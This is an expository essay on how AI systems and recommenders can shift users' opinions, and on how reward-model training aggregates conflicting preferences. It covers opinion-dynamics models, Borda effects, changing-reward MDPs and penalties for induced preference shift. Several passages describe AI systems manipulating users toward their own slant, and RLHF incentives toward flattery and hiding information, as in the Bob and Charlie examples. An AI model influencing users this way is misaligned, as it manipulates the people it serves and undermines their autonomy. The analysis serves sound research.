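With k = 0.2, m = 0.9, q = 0.8 and x0 = 0.4, the AI moves each first message by 0.04, from 0.40 to 0.44. Readers give their original view a weight of one fifth, so they move by only 0.032, to 0.432. They then write messages from this new view, and the AI edits those too. Each round shifts opinion by 72 per cent as much as the round before, for a total shift of 0.114. Opinion settles at 0.514, past the midpoint, although no edit moves a message by more than 0.04.

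The shift in the average is thus 2.9 times the shift in a single message. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the multiplier is

(1 − k) / [k + (1 − k)(1 − m)]

even when users start with different views, provided that they have equal anchoring and each receives as much attention as they give. It exceeds 1 when m(1 − k) is greater than k, which for m = 0.9 means anchoring below about 0.47.

The multiplier is a poor measure of the total effect because it is largest when the editor makes the smallest changes. With the other values as before, m = 0.99 gives a multiplier of 3.8 and a total shift of 0.015, while m = 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.3 and a total shift of 0.27.

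This kind of influence can shift users' opinions without making them more alike than conversation already does. Suppose that half of the users start at 0.2 and half at 0.6, and everyone listens equally to everyone. Without the AI, they settle at 0.36 and 0.44. With it, they settle at about 0.47 and 0.55. The AI raises the average by 0.11, but the groups end up 0.08 apart in both cases. A study that measured only the diversity of opinion would not detect the AI's effect.

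### The network simulations

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a sample of the Twitter network with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. To make the AI editor realistic, they had gemma-3-12b-it, a language model from Google, rewrite posts on contested topics and fitted a curve to the slant it introduced. They gave each user an innate opinion near 0.25 or 0.75, let the AI edit every post by a chosen fraction of users, and ran each simulation for 100 rounds with 20 different random draws.

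In one set of runs on abortion, 40 per cent of users leaned in favour and anchoring averaged 0.3. Without the AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. The AI's edits leaned in favour, and the average opinion became more favourable as more people used it. The researchers then varied users' anchoring and the balance of their innate opinions, and compared populations where 60 per cent used the AI with populations where nobody did. Opinion always shifted towards the AI's slant, and it shifted more when anchoring was weaker. The shift was largest when the two camps were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one. The largest shift was 8.9 times the average change that one round of editing would make to users' innate opinions. Samples from Facebook and Google Plus, with about 4,000 and 108,000 users, gave similar results.

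The figure of 8.9 is an extreme. In the linear formula, such a multiplier requires anchoring of about 0.1 or less, and the simulation includes no evidence on how firmly real users hold their views. It also assumes that the people who use the AI accept every edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues write that linking the model to real effects would take a large study of users on an actual platform. Their simulations show that amplification doesn't depend on the equal anchoring and balanced attention that the proof assumes. In the simulations on the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some individual opinions never settled, although the average did.

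The AI in this model never learns from users, so it isn't a complete aggregator. If the developer retrained it on the edited posts, q might change, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

### When reliance is not constant

All these results assume that people give a source the same weight however far it is from their own view. In the bounded-confidence model of Hegselmann and Krause, people listen only to views close enough to their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues that adds AI systems with fixed opinions to such a model. A limit on distance can remove a stubborn agent's effect. If users at 40 ignore anything more than 30 points away, a system at 80 has no influence on them. But a system at 65 would draw them to 65 if they had no anchoring, and its developer could then move the target to 80 and draw them there too.

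Users may also react against a system they distrust. In the example with anchoring of 0.2, a 1 per cent push away from the target would leave the average at 38.3, whereas the pull raised it to 41.5. Without anchoring, the same push would drive users further away each round until they reached the end of the scale. If half the users felt the pull and half the push, the two effects would cancel in the average. None of the models that predict convergence on the system's position includes this reaction.

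A published result can change how firmly people hold their views. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a series of discussions that each end in a vote. After each vote, everyone becomes partially or fully stubborn in the next discussion, depending on how close their opinion is to the result. Despite these changes in stubbornness, opinions settle in any fixed network where everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and under some starting conditions people reach consensus. The model doesn't include a system with a position of its own.

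Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which people became less anchored as the views around them moved away from their innate opinion, and used the AI less as their own views became stronger. The average still moved in the direction of the AI's slant. It moved further when anchoring was less sensitive to surrounding views and AI use was more sensitive to the strength of people's own views. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the basic model, in which weaker anchoring and wider use of the AI both increase the shift. The paper doesn't explain this, and the result is a reason not to apply the simple formula to people who adjust their behaviour.

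### Users who stop clicking

The most direct objection to these models is that people can stop using a system that is changing them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a user who repeatedly receives the same recommendation, u. If the user clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion (weight α), their latest opinion (weight β) and the recommendation (weight 1 − α − β). If they don't click, it is a weighted average of only their innate and latest opinions, with the weights in the ratio α to β.

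The opinion of a user who always clicks ends at η x0 + (1 − η) u, where x0 is the user's innate opinion, u is the position of the articles, and η = α/(1 − β). For example, on a scale from −1 (fully against a proposal) to 1 (fully in favour), a user with an innate opinion of −1 might see only articles at 1. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, this user ends at 0.25, mildly in favour. If the user then stops clicking, the distance to the innate opinion falls by 60 per cent in each step, from 1.25 to 0.08 after three steps.

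Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also consider a less drastic policy. The user divides time into blocks, clicks for the first part of each block and abstains for the rest. If the user's opinion has drifted further than a chosen tolerance by the end of a block, the user clicks less in the next one. In the long run, the drift stays within the tolerance at the start of each block, though it may be larger while the user is clicking. Users who click less see less content they would have enjoyed, so the policy is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their original opinion.

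The recovery follows largely from the model's assumptions. Only the recommendation pulls users away from their innate opinions, so they must return to those opinions once they stop clicking. The adaptive policy also requires users to remember what they originally thought and notice how far they have moved, which someone who slowly came to like long answers may not be able to do.

Clicking less protects users less well when other people also influence their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, add a social network and let the user cut the probability of clicking whenever the drift is too large. They prove that this probability falls to zero if the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions stay far enough from the user's innate opinion. The platform can still influence the user through neighbours who click. Suppose that everyone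 in the example starts at −1 and the neighbours click on everything, ending at 0.25. A user who never clicks then ends at −0.5. Not clicking reduces the user's drift from 1.25 to 0.5, but a user who would tolerate a drift of only 0.2 cannot reduce it further by clicking less.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove their results for a platform that never changes its recommendation. In their numerical experiments, the platform occasionally tries new content and otherwise repeats whatever has earned it the highest reward so far. The reward depends on the user's clicks. A real platform also learns from some users' clicks what to show others. When some people stop clicking, it trains mainly on those who continue, whose opinions have moved furthest toward its recommendations.

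*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a recommender that learns from many users. The users like, dislike or ignore each video and vary in how long they watch it. The recommender chooses each user's next video based on these responses and on what is popular with other users. It has no position of its own and does not draw everyone to one point. Initially neutral populations were the most likely to polarise, already polarised ones did not become more so, and viral content reduced polarisation.

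Davidson and Ye describe two results from an earlier simulation by Perra and Rocha. When opinions were equally common at the start, all but one of the ways of sorting users' timelines left the balance unchanged. But when the recommender inserted a particular stance into the timelines, opinions quickly moved toward it.

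## What fixed weights get wrong about whose preferences count

In the models so far, the developer sets the training weights and the aggregator applies them. In a real system, the weights that take effect can differ from the developer's, even before anyone's preferences change. The usual argument for fixed weights is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

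Harsanyi considered a group that has to choose between uncertain prospects, and he made three assumptions. Each member's preferences are consistent enough that a utility function can describe them, so the member prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. The group's own choices are consistent in the same sense. And if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

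U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The last assumption means that the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each member's expected utility is halfway between that member's utilities for the two prospects, and the group's must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice, has this property for every pair of prospects.

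Averaging is a special case of maximizing the weighted sum of users' utilities. If each user's utility falls with the square of the distance between an answer's length and the length they prefer, the best length is the weighted average of the preferred lengths, which is what the aggregators in the earlier models compute. If utility falls with the distance itself, the best length is the weighted median.

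The theorem does not determine the weights. It even allows negative weights unless we also assume that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. People's choices between prospects don't show how one person's utility compares with another's. Multiplying Anna's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the group's choices unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides what counts as an equal gain for two people.

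### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model is the formula that connects reward scores with choices, and it gives each answer one score even when raters disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. In an election with three candidates, the Borda count gives two points for each first-place vote and one for each second-place vote. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count amounts to the average share of comparisons it wins.

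The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking answers by score produces the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. If the model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising its score would improve the fit, so at the best fit each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the two rankings match.

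Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B scores highest, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. The fitted model predicts that 63 per cent of raters would choose B over A, when only 45 per cent do. If the chatbot always gives the highest-scoring answer, the minority gets its first choice and the majority its second, even though every rater had equal weight.

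The majority could prevent this by pretending to rank B last. A would then have 1.10 points per rater, C 1.00 and B 0.90, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport this way, in which case the developer would be training on tactical votes.

A comparison also records which answer someone prefers but not how much. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes the information. If a fifth of users would gain 10 units of utility from reading it and the rest would lose 1, the average gain is 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80 per cent of comparisons with answers that omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues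 prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer for 52 per cent of these prompts, a model trained on the harmlessness ratings for 4 per cent, and a model trained on both for 25 per cent. The researchers then used both sets of ratings to fit a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the figure for the combined ratings from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary questions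 of helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The raters disagreed because they had different instructions, so the test shows that pooling ratings can hide a conflict, but it doesn't show how often groups of users have conflicts of this kind.

### Answers that the system itself supplies

Without C, the result reverses, and A beats B by 55 to 45. Including C determines whether A or B wins, even though nobody prefers C to B. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains that the Borda count violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the requirement that a group's choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two.

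C can have this effect even when it is uncommon. Halpern and colleagues define an answer's Borda score by its win rate against the mix of answers the raters see. B's win rate against C is 45 percentage points higher than A's. Its win rate against either A or B is 5 points lower than A's, counting an answer as tied with itself. B therefore scores higher than A whenever C makes up more than a tenth of the mix.

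In RLHF, the chatbot usually generates the mix of answers that people rate. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies can change the scores even though it doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. Stanford adds that the people who collect ratings may oversample long or controversial answers. In both cases, the system affects the outcome before it changes anyone's preferences.

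Retraining can then reverse the result again. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its score. If A, B and C start equally common and the strength of training is 2, C's share falls from a third to about 3 per cent. If the developer collects the next comparisons from the retrained chatbot, C's share is below the threshold of a tenth, so A scores higher than B. Only the comparisons have changed, but a developer who saw just the two winners might think that users' tastes had changed.

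Another seemingly technical choice has the same effect. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the scores. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A then ranks first whether or not C is present. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions.

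### Raters who supply more comparisons

Ordinary pooling gives each comparison equal weight, so someone who rates 200 pairs counts twenty times as much as someone who rates ten. The people who volunteer may also differ from the people who will use the system.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, propose a remedy based on sortition, the selection of citizens' assemblies by lot. A lottery draws a panel that meets quotas for age, gender, education and other characteristics, while keeping volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. In the "Hard Panel" version, the developer trains only on comparisons from the people drawn. In the "Soft Panel" version, the developer trains on everyone's comparisons and weights each person by their chance of selection. Both versions divide a person's weight by the number of comparisons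 they supplied, so rating more pairs doesn't give anyone more influence.

Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are men, and a panel of ten must have five men and five women. Each man's chance of selection is 5/80 and each woman's is 5/20, so a woman's ratings get four times the weight of a man's.

Sana and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset with 57,750 usable comparisons from 1,394 raters. They drew a panel of 145 to match the US adult population and trained versions of Meta's language model Llama. The models then answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they fitted the principles. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model did so in 52.0 per cent.

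The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what representative weights achieve. Averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, the Hard Panel has the same training objective as the Soft Panel, so the weights alone cannot explain the gap between them. The gap could be due to chance, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel and their margins of error cover variation between questions but not between panels. It could also come from repetition, since the Hard Panel model saw each of its 5,737 comparisons about twenty times, whereas the model trained on everyone saw each comparison twice. Shorter training for the Hard Panel left the order of the models unchanged, which makes repetition a less likely explanation but does not rule out chance.

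Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, because the researchers matched the panel to American demographics without requiring American raters. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are an imperfect proxy for values. Their method also corrects only the training weights. In the earlier two-group example, the majority had its fair two thirds of the training weight but still ended with an influence share of 0.71.

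### People who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) drop this assumption and ask what a system that serves several people should do. They look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each person judges it by their own beliefs, meaning that no other policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

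They prove that such a policy has to shift its weights as events unfold. It judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had given to what the system has since observed:

new weightᵢ ∝ old weightᵢ × Pᵢ(observations).

Suppose Ruth and Tom start with equal weights, and Ruth gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 while Tom gives it 0.1. If it rains, multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If they had independently made the same forecasts for the next day, a second day of rain would raise Ruth's weight to about 0.99.

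A variant of Critch and Russell's example shows why two people who share an assistant might agree to let its weights depend on whose forecast proves right. The assistant will divide a cake tomorrow, and each person values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. If the weights stay equal, the assistant splits the cake and each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the weather, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% sure of their own forecast. Both therefore prefer the bet, and Critch and Russell prove that no policy with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

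The case for calling the result fair is that Ruth and Tom both wanted the bet, and Ruth rated her chance of winning as high as Tom rated his. But the bet appeals to both only because they disagree about the chance of rain. It is worth taking for Ruth only if that chance is above two thirds, and for Tom only if it is below one third, so no single forecast makes it worth taking for both. The split produces 40 units of utility whatever the weather, and the bet produces 30. Rain also doesn't weaken Tom's wish for cake.

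The theorem assumes that people know each other's beliefs and, after considering them, don't want to revise their own. Two companies negotiating a contract might come close to this, but millions of chatbot users don't. Critch and Russell also note that the parties must be willing to keep to the agreement after the bets settle, and Tom has little reason to. If a public system worked this way without such an agreement, it would give the preferences of well-informed people more weight on questions where their information doesn't matter. In a feedback loop, it would also give more weight to people who foresaw the system's influence, such as someone who correctly predicted that a chatbot would make people like long answers.

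Critch and Russell's result shows that a developer who permanently fixes the weights on users' preferences may have to turn down arrangements that every user would have preferred. It does not describe what current systems do.

### Models that learn from each other

Sometimes nobody chooses the weights. For example, several hospitals might each train a model on their own patients' preferences and let it learn from the other hospitals' models without sharing the data. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, works out which aggregation rule such a process follows. The underlying preferences stay fixed, while each model revises how likely it is to give each answer.

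In every round, a model raises the probability of answers that its own raters prefer, but it is penalized for moving away from a reference. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. A setting called the temperature determines the penalty's weight, so a model with a high temperature stays close to its reference. The outcome depends on the reference and on what the model's answers are compared with.

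| Reference | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Its own starting version | A fixed standard | Each model ends separately, with no influence from the others |
| An average of the models it observes | A fixed standard | All models converge on the answer with the highest weighted sum of rewards |
| Its own starting version | The other models' current answers | Disagreement usually persists, and no single set of weights applies |
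| An average of the models it observes | The other models' current answers | The models together favour the answers that win weighted comparisons |

The second row resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum. Each model's weight is s/T, where s is its influence share from the DeGroot model and T is its temperature. Halving a model's temperature therefore doubles its weight, so this technical setting affects how much each model counts, as a voting weight would.

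Vojnović illustrates this with a central model that has an influence share of 0.25 and two others that have 0.375 each. The central model's raters strongly prefer answer P (reward 6) to answer Q (reward 0), while the other two groups mildly prefer Q (reward 1) to P (reward 0). When the temperatures are equal and the standard is fixed, P's total is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and Q's is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three models converge on P. If the central model's temperature were four times as high, P's total would fall to 0.375 and Q would win.

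If the models compare their answers with each other's, Q wins even at equal temperatures. The comparisons record only how often one answer beats another, so even the strongest preference can count for no more than winning every time. The central group's strong preference therefore adds at most 0.5 above an even chance, or 0.125 after multiplying by its weight of 0.25. The other groups prefer Q 73 per cent of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance, or about 0.17 after multiplying by their combined weight of 0.75.

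Vojnović also tested the second rule on three language models he had trained on different qualities in a set of human ratings. They reached the answer the formula predicts, whether one model's extra weight came from its temperature or from the attention it received. This checks the mathematics in a small case, but it doesn't show that companies' models influence each other in this way.

### Weighing the effects on people

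In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) accept Harsanyi's weighted sum but apply it to a system's effects on people instead of to pooled ratings. They fit a separate utility function for each person and calculate how much that person gains or loses from the system's decisions compared with random choices. A developer can then maximize the weighted total while capping how much any one person loses.

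Limiting how much anyone may lose changes the weights. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between X and Y for two people with equal weights of 0.5. Under X, the first person gains 3 and the second loses 2, while Y reverses these gains and losses. Always choosing X gives the best total. If nobody may lose more than 1 on average, the system can choose X only three times in four, so the first person gains 1.5 on average and the second loses 1. Without the limit, a developer would have to raise the second person's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 for this compromise to be optimal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, such a limit gives extra weight to the people it protects, and that the amount depends on what everyone else wants.

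They tried the method on a dataset of 2,387 raters' preferences between chatbot answers. Whether they maximised the unrestricted total or imitated ordinary RLHF, some people did worse than under random choice. A limit on losses removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average gain, mostly because protecting a small number of people substantially reduced everyone else's gains.

The effects in this test are calculated from people's choices, not from observing what happened to them. The calculation also brings back the problem of comparing different people's utilities. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a large difference in utility means only that someone makes the same choice almost every time, so a person who chooses consistently may count for more than one who cares just as much but chooses erratically. Wojtowicz and colleagues list as one limitation the assumption that a person's utility is a weighted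 sum of an answer's measurable features.

### The case for simple averaging

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. In the example with three answers, B may well be the best choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the strength of the Borda count, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Critics reply that it favours bland answers for the same reason.

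Pooled comparisons also rank answers correctly by average utility when disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Disagreement over which of two summaries is clearer may come close to this, but disagreement between rich and poor students over grant information doesn't. Ignoring the strength of preferences also has an advantage, because a system that gave strong preferences their full weight could serve a small group of extremists.

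The majority's loss in the example also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a chatbot gives each answer with its fitted probability, instead of always giving the top answer, its average effect on each person is the same as if it followed the choice of a randomly picked rater on each question. This holds only if the chatbot gets the same questions in use as in training. With this sampling, a group's weight is its share of the ratings. Raters who always choose the answer they prefer gain nothing by lying, but raters whose choices are partly random can still gain by exaggerating.

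In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues against using a single average of users' preferences. If 60 per cent of users want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, a chatbot can give each group what it wants, within safety limits that apply to everyone. She accepts that this could create filter bubbles and make manipulation easier, but considers the risks manageable. Her argument is convincing for the length or tone of an answer, but it doesn't help a town decide whether to close a street to cars, because everyone must live with the same decision and someone has to choose how to combine the votes.

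## What fixed weights get wrong when preferences change

Any weights a developer chooses apply to preferences that people stated at a particular time. If those preferences later change, the developer also has to decide whether to count the earlier ones or the later ones. That decision is harder if the system caused some of the change.

### How much answers change without a system

People change their answers even when nobody tries to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients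 and facts reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

These figures include reversals within a single session of about 22 minutes, so they do not measure drift. To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. The predictions agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12. Over one or two weeks, people were often inconsistent but showed little lasting change. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

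They also trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers it had not seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable than the median, both in their repeated answers and from session to session, than for the 147 who were more stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone picks the same patient four times in five, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong about one answer in five.

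The models also became less accurate over time. When Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in the least stable group increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically clear for three of the four training sessions, but it was only a few percentage points. Errors increased less in the other groups.

Participants whose answers to the repeated pairs were most consistent relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow considered ones, but both produce the same choices. An aggregator with a long memory averages out random reversals, but it also responds late when people change their minds.

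### When the system's actions change the reward

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. The system observes a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the situation includes the person's outlook θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. An action a can change both the state s and the outlook, with probabilities

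T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each outlook has its own reward function. The same action can therefore earn a high reward under one outlook and a low one under another.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob values each showing at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist values it at +100. The table covers five rounds, starting with ordinary Bob, and assumes that doing nothing is worth 0 to both versions of Bob.

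| Outlook that counts | Total if the system always shows them | Total if it never does | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial outlook | −500 | 0 | Never |
| His current outlook in each round | 300 | 0 | Always |
| His final outlook | 500 | 0 | Always |

With the current outlook, the system loses 100 once by influencing Bob and then gains 100 in every later round, so its total is positive from the third round onward. With the final outlook, its total is positive even if there is only one round, because Bob judges the action after it has changed him.

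Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing methods, though they note that the matches are simplified. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time serves the current outlook, since users click on what they want at that moment. RLHF for chatbots is closer to the final outlook, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to win approval by any available means, including flattery and hiding information.

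Serving Bob's initial outlook seems safe only because he started out as ordinary Bob. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system always shows him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it converts him again. It can block changes that people want in the same way. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns its reward model from a user, Charlie, while he approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting fresh ratings doesn't necessarily prevent this lock-in, because a user whom the system has kept in one outlook may ask for more of the same.

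Serving a person's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, so an assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life (a reward of −10 per round), but the assistant keeps him writing because his earlier self wanted to be a poet.

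The numbers alone don't determine which outlook should count. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it, and many people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans is only a partial solution. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system serving people's current preferences will influence those preferences if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the average reward it can earn per round. A system that looks only one step ahead has no such incentive, but it may choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, a loss that a system planning further ahead could take into account.

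### Penalties for shifting preferences

A developer could instead let the system serve current preferences but charge it for changing them:

reward − p × (distance between the user's preferences with the system and without it).

The number p is the penalty for each unit of induced preference shift. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed estimating and penalising such shifts in recommender systems.

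The paper with the Bob example includes a stricter version, which maximises the current reward but forbids the system from altering how the person's outlook would otherwise have developed. This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples the only acceptable policy is then to do nothing. It would also prevent a tutor or therapy chatbot from changing people in ways they would welcome.

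A milder version evaluates each action by the outlook the person would have had at that time without the system. This allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't rule out influence. The would-be poet would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still has an incentive to push him into a life he dislikes.

All these methods need an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Suppose a user would have kept wanting answers at 40 on the length scale, and a chatbot could gain 10 extra units of reward by moving that user to 60. If the estimate is correct and the penalty is 0.6 per point of distance from it, the shift incurs a penalty of 12, which outweighs the gain. But if the developer wrongly estimates that the user would have drifted to 55 anyway, the penalty is 3 for moving the user to 60 and 9 for leaving the user at 40, so it encourages the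 influence it was meant to prevent.

Such errors are likely because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. It is also unclear what "without the system" means. A recommender feed could show posts in chronological order, but that order also influences people, and someone with no feed would spend the time on something else. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution where it is hardest to define. People who never use the system may not be a clean comparison either, because in Wu and colleagues' platform model, even the preferences of a user who ignored the platform drifted through contact with others.

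Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule called ParetoUD. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as having no system by the standards of every outlook the person could reach. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that no other improves on by all of those standards. It permits influence if the person would approve of it even before being influenced. In Bob's case, it allows only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all, including the three in the table, and found that each risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

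### Counting past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew avoids choosing a single version of the person. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of what their past, present and anticipated future selves value. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, apply this idea to AI assistants. A simple version has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum, with one person's successive selves in place of different people:

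value of an option = Σ (weight of a self) × (value to that self).

This would give the therapy chatbot a reason to consider the Charlie who may later question his habits.

A system can change the selves whose preferences are being summed. Suppose we give Bob one self for each of the five rounds and weight each self by 1/5. If the system does nothing, all five are ordinary Bobs, and the option is worth 0. If it always shows conspiracy theories, the first Bob values the whole sequence at −500 and each of the four converts values it at 500, for a weighted sum of 300. The converts outweigh the original Bob, although they exist only because of the system. Carroll and colleagues write more generally that combining preferences over time is harder than combining them across people, because AI can influence later preferences. The same problem arises across people when an aggregator changes its users'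 preferences.

Giving the initial self more than half the weight would protect Bob here, but the same weight would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. A developer could instead count only the selves who would have existed without the system, but identifying them requires the same uncertain estimate that a penalty does.

It is also hard to predict how a person will change. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people's values as well as their knowledge. They write that an assistant will mostly be unable to foresee how such experiences would change its user.

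### An assistant with a dated picture of its user

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives no weight to the user's future selves. They model the harm this causes when the world changes.

Each user has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of the user's values. External conditions determine which values serve the user best, as when a new technology makes old customs impractical, and users do better the closer their values are to these. In each step, the user's values move part of the way toward the best values for the conditions and part of the way toward the assistant's estimate. The assistant also moves its estimate part of the way toward the user's current values.

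Suppose conditions move by 0.01 per step. At each step, users close a tenth of their gap to conditions through their own learning, while the assistant pulls them toward its picture of them by 0.3 times their distance from it. If the assistant's learning rate is 0.05, its picture must trail the user by 0.2 to move 0.01 per step, since 5 per cent of 0.2 is 0.01. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per step. To move forward by 0.01, the user has to gain 0.07 per step from learning, which requires a gap of 0.70 between the user and conditions.

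| Assistant's learning rate | How far its picture trails the user | Pull back per step | User's lag behind conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| No assistant | – | 0 | 0.10 |

In general, without social influence, the lag is

v(1 + a/l) / w,

where v is the speed of change, a the assistant's pull, l its learning rate and w the user's own learning (not a training weight here). If everyone faces the same conditions and influence between people is mutual, adding social influence leaves the average user's lag unchanged.

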